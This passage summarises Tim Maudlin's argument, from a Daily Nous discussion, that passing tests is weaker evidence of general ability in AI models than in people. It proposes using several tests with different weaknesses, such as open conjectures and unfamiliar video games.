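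In the discussion at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin argues that passing a test may be weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person. A shopper can normally recognise fruit in a grocery store with a quick look, but that would not be enough if many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit and the shopper knew that some of them might be on the shelf. Developers have likewise spent years training models to do well on tests.

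The evidence still has some value, but this is a reason to use tests with different weaknesses. Leaked answers could explain a high exam score, but not a proof of a conjecture that had been open for 64 years. Intensive training in mathematics could explain both, but not success in an unfamiliar video game.
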